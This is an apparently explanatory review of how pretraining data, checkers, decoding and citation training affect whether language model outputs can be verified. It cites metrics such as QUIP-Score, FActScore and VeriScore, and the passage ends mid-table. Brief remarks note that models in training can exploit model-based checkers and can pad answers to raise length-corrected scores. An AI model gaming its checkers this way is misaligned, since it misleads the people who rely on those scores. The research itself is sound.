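# How Pretraining Data Affects Whether a Language Model's Outputs Can Be Checked

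## What it means for a model's output to be checkable

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step, it estimates how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. It gets this ability from its corpus, the text its developers train it on. Its output may be right, wrong or partly right, and usually reads well in all three cases. An output is checkable, or verifiable, to the extent that a given checker, with given time and sources, can establish whether it is right. The checker can be a person, a program such as a compiler, or a second language model. Developers choose what goes into the corpus, and their choices might make outputs easier or harder to check.

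### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model starts with random parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A training program feeds it a stretch of the corpus and, at every position, compares the model's prediction with the token that follows. It then changes the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. In symbols, pretraining lowers the sum of −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) over all tokens wₜ of the corpus. This formula has no term for truth, so the model is trained to predict the tokens of false sentences in the same way as those of true ones.

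Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, is generally not yet fit for practical applications. Post-training uses instructions, preferences or rewards to turn it into an assistant. Many developers now add a stage between the two called mid-training, a term with no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for a phase that mixes general text with more specialised text, such as code, mathematics and instructions. This phase is shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training.

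*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes an open flagship model with 375 billion parameters, trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in mid-training. The model then went through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a checker scores the outcomes, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

Researchers who cannot afford to pretrain a model from scratch often use continual pretraining, in which they continue next-token training of a pretrained model on new or relabelled text. Others run their experiments in post-training. Results from either may not carry over to pretraining from scratch, so every result should be reported with the training stage and model size.

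### What developers can change in a corpus

The simplest intervention is to keep some documents and drop others. The rules can be crude. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes C4, a widely used corpus made from a public web archive by applying a language filter and blocklists and removing code. Newer pipelines add quality classifiers, small models that score each document. The *K2-Horizon* team scored 7.75 billion web documents with three classifiers and assigned each document's quality tier by its highest score, so a high score from one classifier was enough to put a document in a high tier.

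Mixing sets the proportions of sources such as web text, books and code. Small experiments can favour the wrong mix for a larger model. In the K2 Team's runs, one mix did best at 1.5 billion parameters, but the team's extrapolation ranked it last of three candidates at 32 billion. Deduplicating removes repeated copies, which changes how often a statement appears in the training data. Labelling attaches information to a document, such as its topic, format or origin. A developer may use the label only to sort the corpus, or may leave it in the text, where the model learns to predict it too.

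Rewriting goes further because it changes the words. *DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of rewriting. A program can delete worthless lines such as advertisements; a language model can repair broken tables and grammar while preserving the content; or a model can add explanations and spell out reasoning. At the last two levels, the model may invent facts, a risk that deletion does not carry. Huang and colleagues therefore had another model compare each rewrite with the original while they prepared their training examples. If that model found invented or lost information, they retried the rewrite up to five times.

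Finally, developers can add synthetic data, which is text that a model has written, either by reworking an existing page or from a topic alone. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports gains from mixing rewritten and original web text in equal parts. The K2 Team's pretraining included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, most of which the team deliberately left unchecked. Nobody compared the mathematical solutions with an answer key or ran the generated code. But in the same corpus, the team appended questions to its best web documents about the documents themselves, such as which words occur exactly three times, and had a program compute the answers. The counts are therefore exact, though answers that depend on automatic recognition of verbs or place names are presumably only as accurate as the recogniser.

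### Checkable by whom, against what, and at what cost

Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019), in *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*, gave an early working definition in which a sentence is verifiable if Wikipedia can corroborate or disprove it. Their fact-checking system labelled each sentence "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and both supported and refuted sentences count as verified. The verdict therefore depends on what Wikipedia contains. A correct sentence about a village council would probably be labelled "not enough information", but the same sentence would be labelled "supported" if the system could check it against the council's minutes.

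Whether an output can be checked depends as much on the effort required as on the sources available. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that a finished Sudoku takes moments to check, that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Preparation can reduce the effort, as when an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark or a good set of tests does the same for a program. The effort also varies by task when language models do the checking. According to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), they check Sudoku well relative to how well they solve it, whereas checking a matrix product takes essentially the same knowledge as computing one.

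### Truth, accuracy and fluency

Truth is a property of a single statement. Accuracy is the share of a set of questions that a model answers correctly. Fluency is only how well the text reads. Verifiability neither guarantees nor requires any of these.

A statement can be true but not yet checkable. Wei gives the example of a novel diet of bison and broccoli. If the diet does make people healthier, a model that recommends it today is right, but confirming the advice would take years. Other statements are false and can be checked immediately. One of the models that Massarelli and colleagues trained continued a passage about Princess Margaret with the claim that she "married into the British Royal Family in 1939". The passage is enough to refute this, because it gives her birth date as 1930 and names King George VI as her father.

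The same experiments show that fluent text is often unsupported. Massarelli and colleagues pretrained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the model picked each next token at random from the most likely ones, human annotators judged 1.4% of sentences ungrammatical and only 27.2% supported.

A checker can also accept false outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of software that marks mathematical answers. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or larger, so it would accept 12,346 when the correct answer was 12,345.

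Raising a model's accuracy can make its outputs harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) post-trained GPT-4-family models on grade-school mathematics. When they rewarded only correct final answers, the models solved more problems, but people with limited time found the solutions harder to evaluate.

### One claim in four forms

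How much work it takes to check a claim depends largely on its form. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a corpus drawn from twelve years of the public web archive Common Crawl, and states what remained after its makers removed exact copies. A model could report that finding in at least four ways.

| Form | How the claim reads | What a reader must do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | Removing exact copies leaves less than a quarter of a web crawl. | Work out which crawl and which method are meant, find a source that measured it, and decide whether it agrees. |
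| Named source | According to *CuraWeb*, 22.4% of documents remained after the removal of exact copies. | Find the paper and the passage, and judge whether the passage supports the sentence. |
| Exact quotation | The step amounted to "compressing 184.9B raw documents to 41.4B unique documents". | Search the paper for these words, then read around them. |
| Executable calculation | 41.4 / 184.9 = 0.2239, or 22.4% | Run the division, and trace both inputs to the paper. |

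More of the checking is mechanical for the forms further down the table. Reading the text around the quotation is still useful, because it shows that the figure covers English pages from many successive snapshots of the web. A single snapshot might well contain far fewer copies, so the bare statement is broader than the evidence for it. The calculation confirms the percentage but not the two numbers behind it, which a model could have invented. With any of the four forms, a reader could check the crawl itself only by obtaining 184.9 billion documents and repeating the count.

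A mechanical check can also go wrong. In the next step of the same pipeline, a filter on web addresses reduced 41.4 billion documents to 39.1 billion. *CuraWeb* reports this as a retention rate of 94.5%, but dividing the two counts gives 94.4%. Rounding in the counts is enough to explain the difference, but a program that required the rates to match to the first decimal place would reject the reported figure, which is probably right.

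### The two errors of a checker

Any checker can accept wrong outputs or reject right ones. Gupta and Joshi write the false acceptance rate as ρ⁺, the probability that the checker accepts an output given that the output is wrong, and the false rejection rate as ρ⁻, the probability that it rejects an output given that the output is right. The quantity J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ measures how well the checker separates right outputs from wrong ones. When J = 0, the checker accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so selecting the outputs it accepts doesn't increase the proportion that are right.

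Kirchner and colleagues also include completeness and soundness in their definition of checkability. Completeness requires that the model produce correct solutions and that the checker accept them. Soundness requires that the checker reject every incorrect solution, including those generated to fool it. Soundness is much harder to achieve than a low error rate on ordinary text, and in practice Kirchner and colleagues only approximate both requirements.

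Checkers can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, and which error is more common depends on the checker. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to the MATH-500 mathematics problems and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Other comparisons favour model-based checkers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found them more accurate than rules on fixed test sets, though easier for a model in training to exploit. Fact-checking systems also make both kinds of error. Human annotators agreed with 80.89% of the "supported" labels that Massarelli and colleagues' system gave to sentences, and the system found fewer than half of the sentences that the annotators considered supported.

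A checker's error rates also depend on which model wrote the solution and how hard the problem is. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as judges of one another's work, without an answer key. A 72-billion-parameter judge rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from a weak model, but only 17% of those from a strong one. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while a strong model's later steps stay consistent with its early mistake. False rejections were concentrated on hard problems, where the judges often worked out their own answer for comparison, got it wrong, and rejected the correct solution.

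Now suppose a developer uses such a checker to choose training text. Take 1,000 solutions, half of them right, and apply the MATH-500 rates. The judge model lets through 419 right solutions and 168 wrong ones, so that about 29% of the selected text is wrong. The rule-based checker lets through 448 right ones and no wrong ones, but 52 correct solutions have vanished. In general, if a share p of the candidates is right, the wrong share of what remains is

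(1 − p)ρ⁺ / [(1 − p)ρ⁺ + p(1 − ρ⁻)].

If a checker accepts a false statement or rejects a true one, next-token training cannot correct the error. The model is trained on the false statement like any other text, and it cannot learn from the true one because the checker removed it from the data.

The texts lost to the second error are seldom a random sample, so the error is more serious than their number suggests. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) examines programs that had to pass tests written by a model. Of the programs that failed, 49% passed tests written by junior human experts. Reviewers also judged 53.6% of the model-written tests correct but incomplete, so faulty programs could pass them. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 3 points higher when fine-tuned on programs that had passed two tests instead of one. Requiring more than two tests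 lowered its scores again and removed hard problems disproportionately.

In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team argues that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, so discarding it over a few bad ones wastes good text and narrows the corpus. This is a reasonable argument against throwing documents away at the scale of trillions of tokens, but correctness still matters. Gureja and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on solutions that passed the tests with fine-tuning on failed solutions to the same problems, and the passing solutions produced a model that scored 3 points higher.

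### Easier to check, or truer?

Whether training data can make outputs easier to check is a different question from whether data chosen by a checker makes outputs truer, and the two need different evidence. To answer the first, a researcher has to measure how often a checker reaches a sound verdict and how much work that takes. An output that the checker quickly shows to be false counts as a success. To answer the second, a researcher needs a standard independent of the checker, because a model trained on data the checker selected may get better scores from it simply by learning to make the same mistakes.

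Pretraining on a trustworthy corpus does not guarantee checkable output. Massarelli and colleagues pretrained the same 124-million-parameter model on four corpora and checked each version's sentences against Wikipedia. The version trained on Wikipedia produced few distinct supported sentences, mainly because it imitated Wikipedia's lists and wrote long strings of names that the checker could not verify. The version trained on news produced more, but the news corpus was also about eight times as large, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the kind of text.

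*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mathematically analyzes a simple statistical model with true parameters θ\* that is repeatedly retrained on the generated data a checker accepts. The checker has its own estimate of these parameters, θ_c, and accepts data that are close enough to it. A single round can bring the model's estimate closer to θ\* because the filter removes noise. Over many rounds, with ever more data, the model's estimate converges to θ_c whatever the value of θ\*, and a stricter checker only speeds this up.

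Simulations with a biased checker behaved as the theorem predicts. There is less evidence from language models. When Yi and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a 135-million-parameter model on its own best news summaries, the scores rose for some rounds and then levelled off. The checker compared the summaries with reference texts, so the experiment shows the plateau but does not test how a mistaken checker would affect a language model.

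## Measuring support with quotations, citations and separate claims

Researchers need a score they can compare before and after a change in the corpus to find out whether the change made a model's outputs easier to check. Most such scores measure support, the share of an output that some source backs up. Some count short strings of characters, while others count citations or separate claims. Support is narrower than verifiability. A false sentence that Wikipedia plainly refutes is easy to check, but it normally scores no higher than a sentence nobody can check.

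### Overlap with a trusted corpus

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, proposed the QUIP-Score (Quoted Information Precision), which measures how much of an output appears word for word in a trusted corpus. A program slides a window of 25 characters, roughly five words, along the output one character at a time and looks up each string. For an output Y and a corpus C,

QUIP(Y; C) = (25-character strings of Y that occur in C) / (all 25-character strings of Y).

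The lookup must use little memory because the corpus is large. Weller and colleagues estimate that a standard overlap metric would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory to hold Wikipedia. They instead use a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored string but occasionally reports one that was not stored. The filter records whether a string occurred, but not how often or where, so a high score indicates that the words come from Wikipedia but not which page they come from.

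Wikipedia pages scored 99.9% on average, but random documents from a large mixed corpus still scored 17.0%, presumably because stock phrases appear in many kinds of text. A faithful paraphrase may score zero, so Weller and colleagues treat the score as a lower bound. Changing one character alters at most 25 windows, whether it is a comma or a digit in a date.

Quoted text can also be false, or true but irrelevant. Weller and colleagues inspected 50 answers from each quarter of the scoring scale and judged 20%, 22%, 12% and 6% of them to be hallucinated, from the lowest-scoring group to the highest. They also asked a model to complete Smokey the Bear's slogan about what "only you" can do. When told to rely on Wikipedia, the model gave a wrong answer and an explanation with more Wikipedia wording, all of it about human memory. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) add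 that the trusted corpus needs to be chosen carefully, and that the score does not distinguish a few long quotations, which they prefer, from many short ones.

### Citations and the sentences they support

A citation points the reader to a page, but that page may not support the sentence. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of support. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. Human annotators excluded sentences that make no claim about the outside world, such as questions to the user. They judged whether an ordinary listener would accept each remaining sentence if it began with "according to the cited pages". In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to four commercial search engines that write their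 own answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence.

The second measure is harder to apply when a citation supports only part of a sentence. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a sentence lists better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol as benefits of cycling. One cited page confirms the first benefit and another confirms the second. Both citations count because the pages together support the whole sentence and neither does so alone. If the pages together left part of the sentence unsupported, neither citation would count.

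Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both measures with an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another. Theirs has 11 billion parameters. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the model judges that passage P implies sentence s, and 0 otherwise. A sentence s with citations C has recall 1 if C is not empty and φ(all passages in C, s) = 1. A citation c is irrelevant if

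φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1,

so that c fails to support the sentence alone and the other citations manage without it. A citation has precision 1 if its sentence has recall 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The program averages recall over the sentences of an answer and precision over its citations.

The two definitions of precision can give very different scores. Suppose the cycling sentence cites two pages on cardiovascular health and one on cholesterol. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, all three citations count, so precision is 3/3. Under Gao and colleagues' rule, both cardiovascular pages are irrelevant because either could be removed without losing support for the sentence, so precision is 1/3. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule overlooks partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) criticises a related case, in which a reasonable citation that supports half the sentence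 counts as redundant because another page supports all of it. It instead scores the claims within a sentence separately.

Checking a citation does not require an entailment model when the answer states a single fact and the dataset names the document that fact came from. For such questions, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare the cited title with the expected one in *CITE PRETRAIN*. They note that this can undercount good citations, because another document may support the same fact.

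None of these rules checks whether the cited page is reliable, so a model that faithfully repeats an unreliable page and cites it has perfect citation recall and precision.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Sentences often mix truth and error. In biographies that ChatGPT wrote in 2023, 40% of sentences contained both supported and unsupported information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore break an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check every one against a chosen source. For an answer y with atomic facts A,

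f(y) = (facts in A that the source supports) / |A|.

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over only the prompts it answers. The formula assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, that all facts matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these roughly meet the assumptions. Even so, they found a Wikipedia page that said a film had won its director "various" awards for a debut director, while a table on Wikipedia listed only one. The news article cited for the "various" awards did not support the claim.

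People did the checking in the first round, at about $4 per biography. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. PerplexityAI also gave citations, but they did not indicate accuracy, since 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported sentences had one.

Min and colleagues then automated the check. A program retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether the fact is true or false. As a judge, ChatGPT was the more accurate on individual facts, but most of its mistakes were false acceptances, so it tended to overestimate the score. A method built on a 7-billion-parameter model came closer to the human score for two of the three systems because its mistakes in the two directions roughly cancelled out. In terms of the two error rates defined earlier, if a share p of the facts is supported, the checker reports

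p(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − p)ρ⁺,

which equals p whenever pρ⁻ = (1 − p)ρ⁺, however large the two rates are. An estimate of this kind may be good enough for ranking models and still be a poor basis for choosing training text, where each verdict matters. The cancelling also depends on whose text is under test. The same method missed ChatGPT's human score by 0.4 points and PerplexityAI's by 9.9.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) replaces Wikipedia with web search. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a language model extracts the claims, rewrites them to resolve vague references, and drops those it classifies as not worth checking. The system then searches Google for evidence on each remaining claim and checks whether the results support it. Song and colleagues object that the filtering step removes claims that could have been checked, while the extraction step lets through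 statements nobody can verify, such as "I am 1000% better".

The VeriScore procedure extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim must describe a single event or state, with any details of time, place or identity needed to pick it out. The extracting model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace a pronoun such as "she" with a name during extraction. The procedure then searches Google for each claim, and a second model reads up to ten results. It accepts the claim only if the results support every part.

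Everything else counts as "unsupported", including claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it cannot settle. Song and colleagues merged the two groups because, when people checked 320 claims, the search results contradicted only nine. An unsupported claim may therefore be false, or short search extracts may not be enough to settle it. For example, one claim was that Japanese people saw stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, but no search result mentioned the tigers and the era together.

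VeriScore also leaves opinions, advice and fiction out of its calculation. This is fair to answers that need them, but a model could replace specific claims with vague remarks and keep the same factual precision. Evaluations therefore also have to report the density of verifiable claims. Song and colleagues counted 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies and 0.03 in its stories.

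Checking an answer claim by claim is slow. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), a typical answer of 14 sentences contains 23 claims. Checking it with VeriScore takes about 100 seconds in total and requires 14 calls to the model that extracts claims, 23 searches, and 23 calls to the model that verifies claims.

### One answer scored three ways

A short answer about Princess Margaret shows how far the scores can differ. The only trusted source in this example is the passage that Massarelli and colleagues gave their models, which names her parents, gives her dates and describes her as the only sibling of Elizabeth II. The first and third of the answer's three sentences cite the passage, and the second cites nothing. The third includes a false claim that one of their models generated about a marriage.

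| Sentence | 25-character strings found in the source | Citation recall | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princess Margaret was the younger daughter of King George VI. | 19 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| She was the only sibling of Queen Elizabeth II. | 16 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| She was born in 1930 and married into the British Royal Family in 1939. | 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| Whole answer | 35 of 157 (22%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

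The answer is 181 characters long, which gives 181 − 24 = 157 windows. The longest stretch that the first sentence shares with the source is 43 characters long, which gives 43 − 24 = 19 matches. The second sentence shares a stretch of 40 characters, which gives 16. Citation precision is 1/2, because only the first of the two citations supports its sentence. The five claims are that Margaret was the king's daughter, was the younger one, was Elizabeth's only sibling, was born in 1930, and married into the family in 1939.

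The second sentence is true and almost a quotation, but it has no citation, so it adds nothing to citation recall. The third is half right. It gets half credit for factual precision and none for citation recall. It also gets no credit in the QUIP-Score, even for the correct birth year, because its wording differs from the trusted corpus. If that corpus were all of Wikipedia, a stock phrase such as "into the British Royal Family" might match, and the false claim would then raise the QUIP-Score.

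Factual precision depends on how finely the extracting model splits the answer into claims. If the model treats "younger daughter of King George VI" as one claim, precision is 3/4, or 75%, for the same answer.

A reader could check the third sentence more easily than the second. The third sentence's citation leads to the passage that refutes it, so the reader can find the error in seconds. The second sentence is true, but the reader must look for a source before confirming it.

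### What the answer leaves out

If the answer stopped after its first sentence, factual precision, citation recall and citation precision would all be 100%, and the QUIP-Score would rise to 19/37, or 51%. Each score is a share of what the answer contains, so omissions don't lower it. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the succession but not how she regained it and became queen. They recommend reporting the number of facts per answer and the share of prompts a model declines. In their results, Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models from 2023, had similar factual precision at equal size, but Vicuna's biographies contained about 51 facts and Alpaca's about 17.

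SAFE builds a correction into the score, and VeriScore adopts it. Let S be the number of supported claims, |C| the number of extracted claims, and K the number of supported claims that earns full marks for recall. Then

P = S / |C|, R = min(S / K, 1), F₁@K = 2PR / (P + R),

with a score of 0 if S = 0. Song and colleagues set K separately for each kind of task, as the median number of claims that the compared models produced. For biographies it was 26. The answer about Princess Margaret then has R = 4/26 and a score of 26%. With K = 4 it would score 89%.

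This score rewards length, sometimes a great deal. As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (|C| + K), so an extra claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported exceeds half the current score. For the Princess Margaret answer, a 13% chance is enough. Once S reaches K, an extra claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim so far. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the score favours long answers. In their tests, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 and an earlier version 56.0, a difference Song and colleagues attribute to the newer version's shorter responses, which averaged about 9 sentences instead of 16. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that length corrections do not stop a model from padding an answer with obvious or repeated claims.

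K also makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the study. If a study adds several long-winded models, the median rises and every short answer scores lower. Not all studies define K the same way. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead of extracted ones, which normally gives a smaller K and higher scores. VeriScore results from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same K.

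K sets how many facts an answer should contain, but not which ones. *Beyond Precision* (2026) lists reference facts from retrieved documents and measures how many the answer covers, giving more weight to the important ones. The passage about Princess Margaret yields about seven facts: her title, birth, death, father, mother, place among the daughters, and sister. The answer covers four, so its unweighted recall is 57%. Checking an answer against even a good list misses some errors. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives the example of an answer that recounts the history of an everyday object in the wrong order, which makes the account wrong even if every statement in it is true.

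### Decoding changes the result

In November 2019, before any of these scores existed, Massarelli and colleagues had models continue passages from the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia pages of 2017 and checked the first five sentences of each continuation. They counted a sentence as verified whether it was supported or refuted, so their experiment comes closer to measuring verifiability than these scores do. They reported supported sentences as a share of all sentences and as a share of verified ones.

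Massarelli and colleagues mainly studied decoding, the rule that turns a model's probabilities into text. Top-k sampling picks each token at random from the k most likely, and top-p sampling picks from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. Beam search keeps several partial continuations and extends those with the highest overall probability. They also tried a hybrid called delayed beam search, which samples the first token of each sentence and completes the rest by beam search. The table gives their automatic evaluation results for one 1.4-billion-parameter model pretrained on news.

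| Decoding method | Distinct four-token sequences per text | Supported, of all sentences | Supported, of verified sentences | Supported, counting repeats once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | 143.5 | 13.0% | 70.2% | 11.1% |
| Top-p sampling | 136.7 | 13.9% | 70.8% | 11.4% |
| Beam search | 59.5 | 25.5% | 84.5% | 11.9% |
| Delayed beam search | 112.1 | 17.5% | 79.0% | 12.7% |

Sampling made the text much less repetitive but also less verifiable. The checker reached a verdict on roughly 19% of sentences from top-k sampling and 30% from beam search, estimated by dividing the third column by the fourth. A likely reason is that a random choice in the middle of a name or date can spoil a sentence that would otherwise have been true.

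Two details weaken the case for beam search. First, much of its lead came from repeating the same fact, and the lead shrinks to less than a percentage point when repeats count once, although its sentences were still refuted less often. Second, the human annotators checked continuations of 200 passages, and the same division applied to their verdicts gives about 66% for top-k sampling and 69% for beam search. The annotators therefore found the two kinds of text about equally checkable, but they found the sampled text wrong more often.

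Switching the decoding method nearly doubled the share of supported sentences, with the corpus and the trained model unchanged. A study that compares corpora by sampling from one model and using beam search on another could easily mistake an effect of decoding for an effect of the corpus, so it has to use the same decoding method for both models. It should also use the same checker. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) runs FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore side by side, and uses GPT-5.4 for every step of all three so that differences between judge models do not affect the comparison.

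The ranking of corpora can depend on the decoding method, even when every model uses the same one. In Massarelli and colleagues' comparison of four corpora, the model trained on news produced the most distinct supported sentences under every decoding method. But it had the highest share of supported sentences among the verified ones only with top-k sampling and delayed beam search. A comparison of corpora is therefore safer if it reports results for several decoding methods.

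## Labelling training documents so that a model can cite them

Developers usually remove a document's web address, author and date before pretraining, so the model learns the content but gets little chance to learn which document it came from. If developers leave a label in the text, such as a title or a code, the model might learn to reproduce it from memory as a citation.

Models already learn some references from ordinary pretraining, because well-known works appear with their authors and titles on many pages. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and looked up all 100 references. Fifteen were correct in every detail, 68 described a real paper but got details such as co-authors or page numbers wrong, and 17 described papers that do not exist. The model reproduced details more accurately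 for papers with more citations, and nearly perfectly for those with more than about 1,200. The sample is small, but the pattern is discouraging because readers need references most for obscure claims. Niimi also checked only whether the papers existed and their details were right. Finding a paper that supports a particular claim, which is what a reader needs, is harder.

### Identifiers in synthetic biographies

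Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train a model directly to cite its training documents. They began with TinyLlama, a pretrained model with 1.1 billion parameters, and 100,000 short documents about fictitious people. Each document mixes facts such as birth dates, universities and employers for two to four people, and each fact occurs in only one document.

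Every document has an identifier made of the first three letters of the surnames of the people it describes, joined in random order. A document about Marleigh Austin, Isaiah Brown, Lora Johnston and Kyle Goodwin, for example, has the identifier bro-goo-aus-joh. A program inserts the identifier into the text between two special markers. Continual pretraining then proceeds as usual, so the model learns to predict the identifier's tokens along with the rest of the document.

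Instruction tuning then trains the model on questions whose target answers end with an identifier. For the question of where Lora Johnston works, the target is her employer followed by bro-goo-aus-joh. Khalifa and colleagues wrote these examples for only half of the documents and tested the model on the other half. The model had trained on the test documents with their identifiers, but not on any examples of citing them. A correct citation therefore shows that the model learned the link between fact and identifier during continual pretraining, and that instruction tuning only taught it to use that link.

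At test time, the model first writes its answer. A program then adds the marker that opens an identifier and lets the model generate only tokens that continue an identifier in the corpus.

The position of the identifier made a large difference. When it appeared once, at the beginning or end of the document, the model cited the test documents poorly. With the identifier at the end, training raises

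p(identifier | the whole document),

while a citation depends on

p(identifier | the question and the answer).

A model can learn to give a document's identifier after the full document without learning to give it after an answer drawn from that document. Inserting the identifier after every sentence brought training closer to the test and worked much better, but it increased the training text by about 80% and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary prose. Khalifa and colleagues also found a way to keep a single identifier at the end, by tuning the model to recite the rest of the document between the answer and the identifier. The text before the identifier then resembled what the model had seen in pretraining. This method harmed the model's prediction of ordinary prose less, but it made every answer longer.

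Even with an identifier after every sentence, the model needed several copies of each document, with the sentences in a different order, to learn to cite it. This is probably because the model can copy every identifier after a document's first. It has to predict only the first from the fact before it, and shuffling changes which fact that is. This would also help explain why documents with more facts were harder to cite, although Khalifa and colleagues attribute that to how little information a short identifier can carry. Repeating facts in other documents made the answers more accurate but did not improve the citations.

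With identifiers after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. It therefore gave both a correct answer and a correct citation for about 42% of all the questions.

Surnames in the identifiers could have given the model a hint, because the questions contain surnames too. Khalifa and colleagues compared the ten most likely identifiers for pairs of questions about different people with the same surname, and found little overlap. In a more convincing experiment, they replaced the surnames with random eight-digit numbers, which contain no hint, and the model still cited the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers. The method can therefore work in principle, but the documents consist of template sentences such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams", and the questions repeat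 the templates almost word for word.

### From synthetic biographies to real documents

In *CITE PRETRAIN*, Huang and colleagues moved the experiment to more realistic text. Their corpus of about 390 million tokens combines Wikipedia articles, web pages from Common Crawl, scientific papers, and a set of invented documents called RepliQA. The RepliQA documents are useful as a control because they describe fictional events and were not available when the models were first pretrained, so a model can know their contents only from the continual pretraining in the experiment.

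The identifiers are document titles. In a preliminary test, a 1-billion-parameter model ranked the right identifier first for 53.3% of scientific papers when the identifiers were titles, but for only 2.0% when they were numbers that encoded groups of similar papers. Titles are also usually easier for people to use. But many web pages lack a good title, so Huang and colleagues had a language model invent one. A reader who searches the web for an invented title may not find the page, and would then need the developers' own index.

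The simplest method, passive indexing, splits each document into 768-token pieces and adds its title to the end of each piece. Active indexing adds synthetic data that trains the model to use the titles in two directions.

The source-to-fact data start from a title. A language model picks out important names, dates and concepts in a document. It then writes questions that mention both the title and one of these items, and gives detailed answers. For example, one question is how a television series is connected to the career of Jack Arnold, according to the Wikipedia article "Jack Arnold (director)". This method produced 1.28 billion tokens.

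In the fact-to-source data, the title follows the fact, as in a citation. A search program collected related passages from two to four documents. A language model then wrote a task that required combining them, and an answer that named a title after each factual statement. A filter removed the roughly 5% of examples with unusable titles. This produced another 1.47 billion tokens, bringing the added text to 2.75 billion, seven times the size of the original corpus.

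Nobody checked whether the synthetic answers were true, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may contain invented facts. One of their printed examples wrongly dates the Western series *Alias Smith and Jones* to the 1950s (it ran from 1971 to 1973) and attributes this to the Wikipedia article on Arnold. Training on such an example teaches the model a false claim together with a citation for it. The corpus also includes 7,593 web pages that GPT-4o wrote because no real page supported certain claims in the training answers. If the model cites one of these pages, the citation may count as support even though the page was written only to provide it.

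After continual pretraining, Huang and colleagues instruction-tuned all models in the same way on about 5,000 questions with cited answers. They then tested the models on four sets of questions, each tied to one part of the corpus. ASQA contains factual questions that need several Wikipedia articles to answer. ELI5 contains Reddit users' requests for explanations, to be answered from web pages. SciQAG contains questions about scientific papers, and RepliQA contains questions about the invented documents. In both of these sets, a citation counts as correct only if it names the one expected source. For ASQA and ELI5, the researchers scored citations with an entailment model.

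The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Citation precision is the share of citations that are correct.

| Questions | Citation precision, instruction tuning only | Citation precision, passive indexing | Citation precision, active indexing | Answer accuracy, passive indexing | Answer accuracy, active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% | 21.5% | 27.6% |
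| ELI5 | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% | 14.5% | 17.6% |
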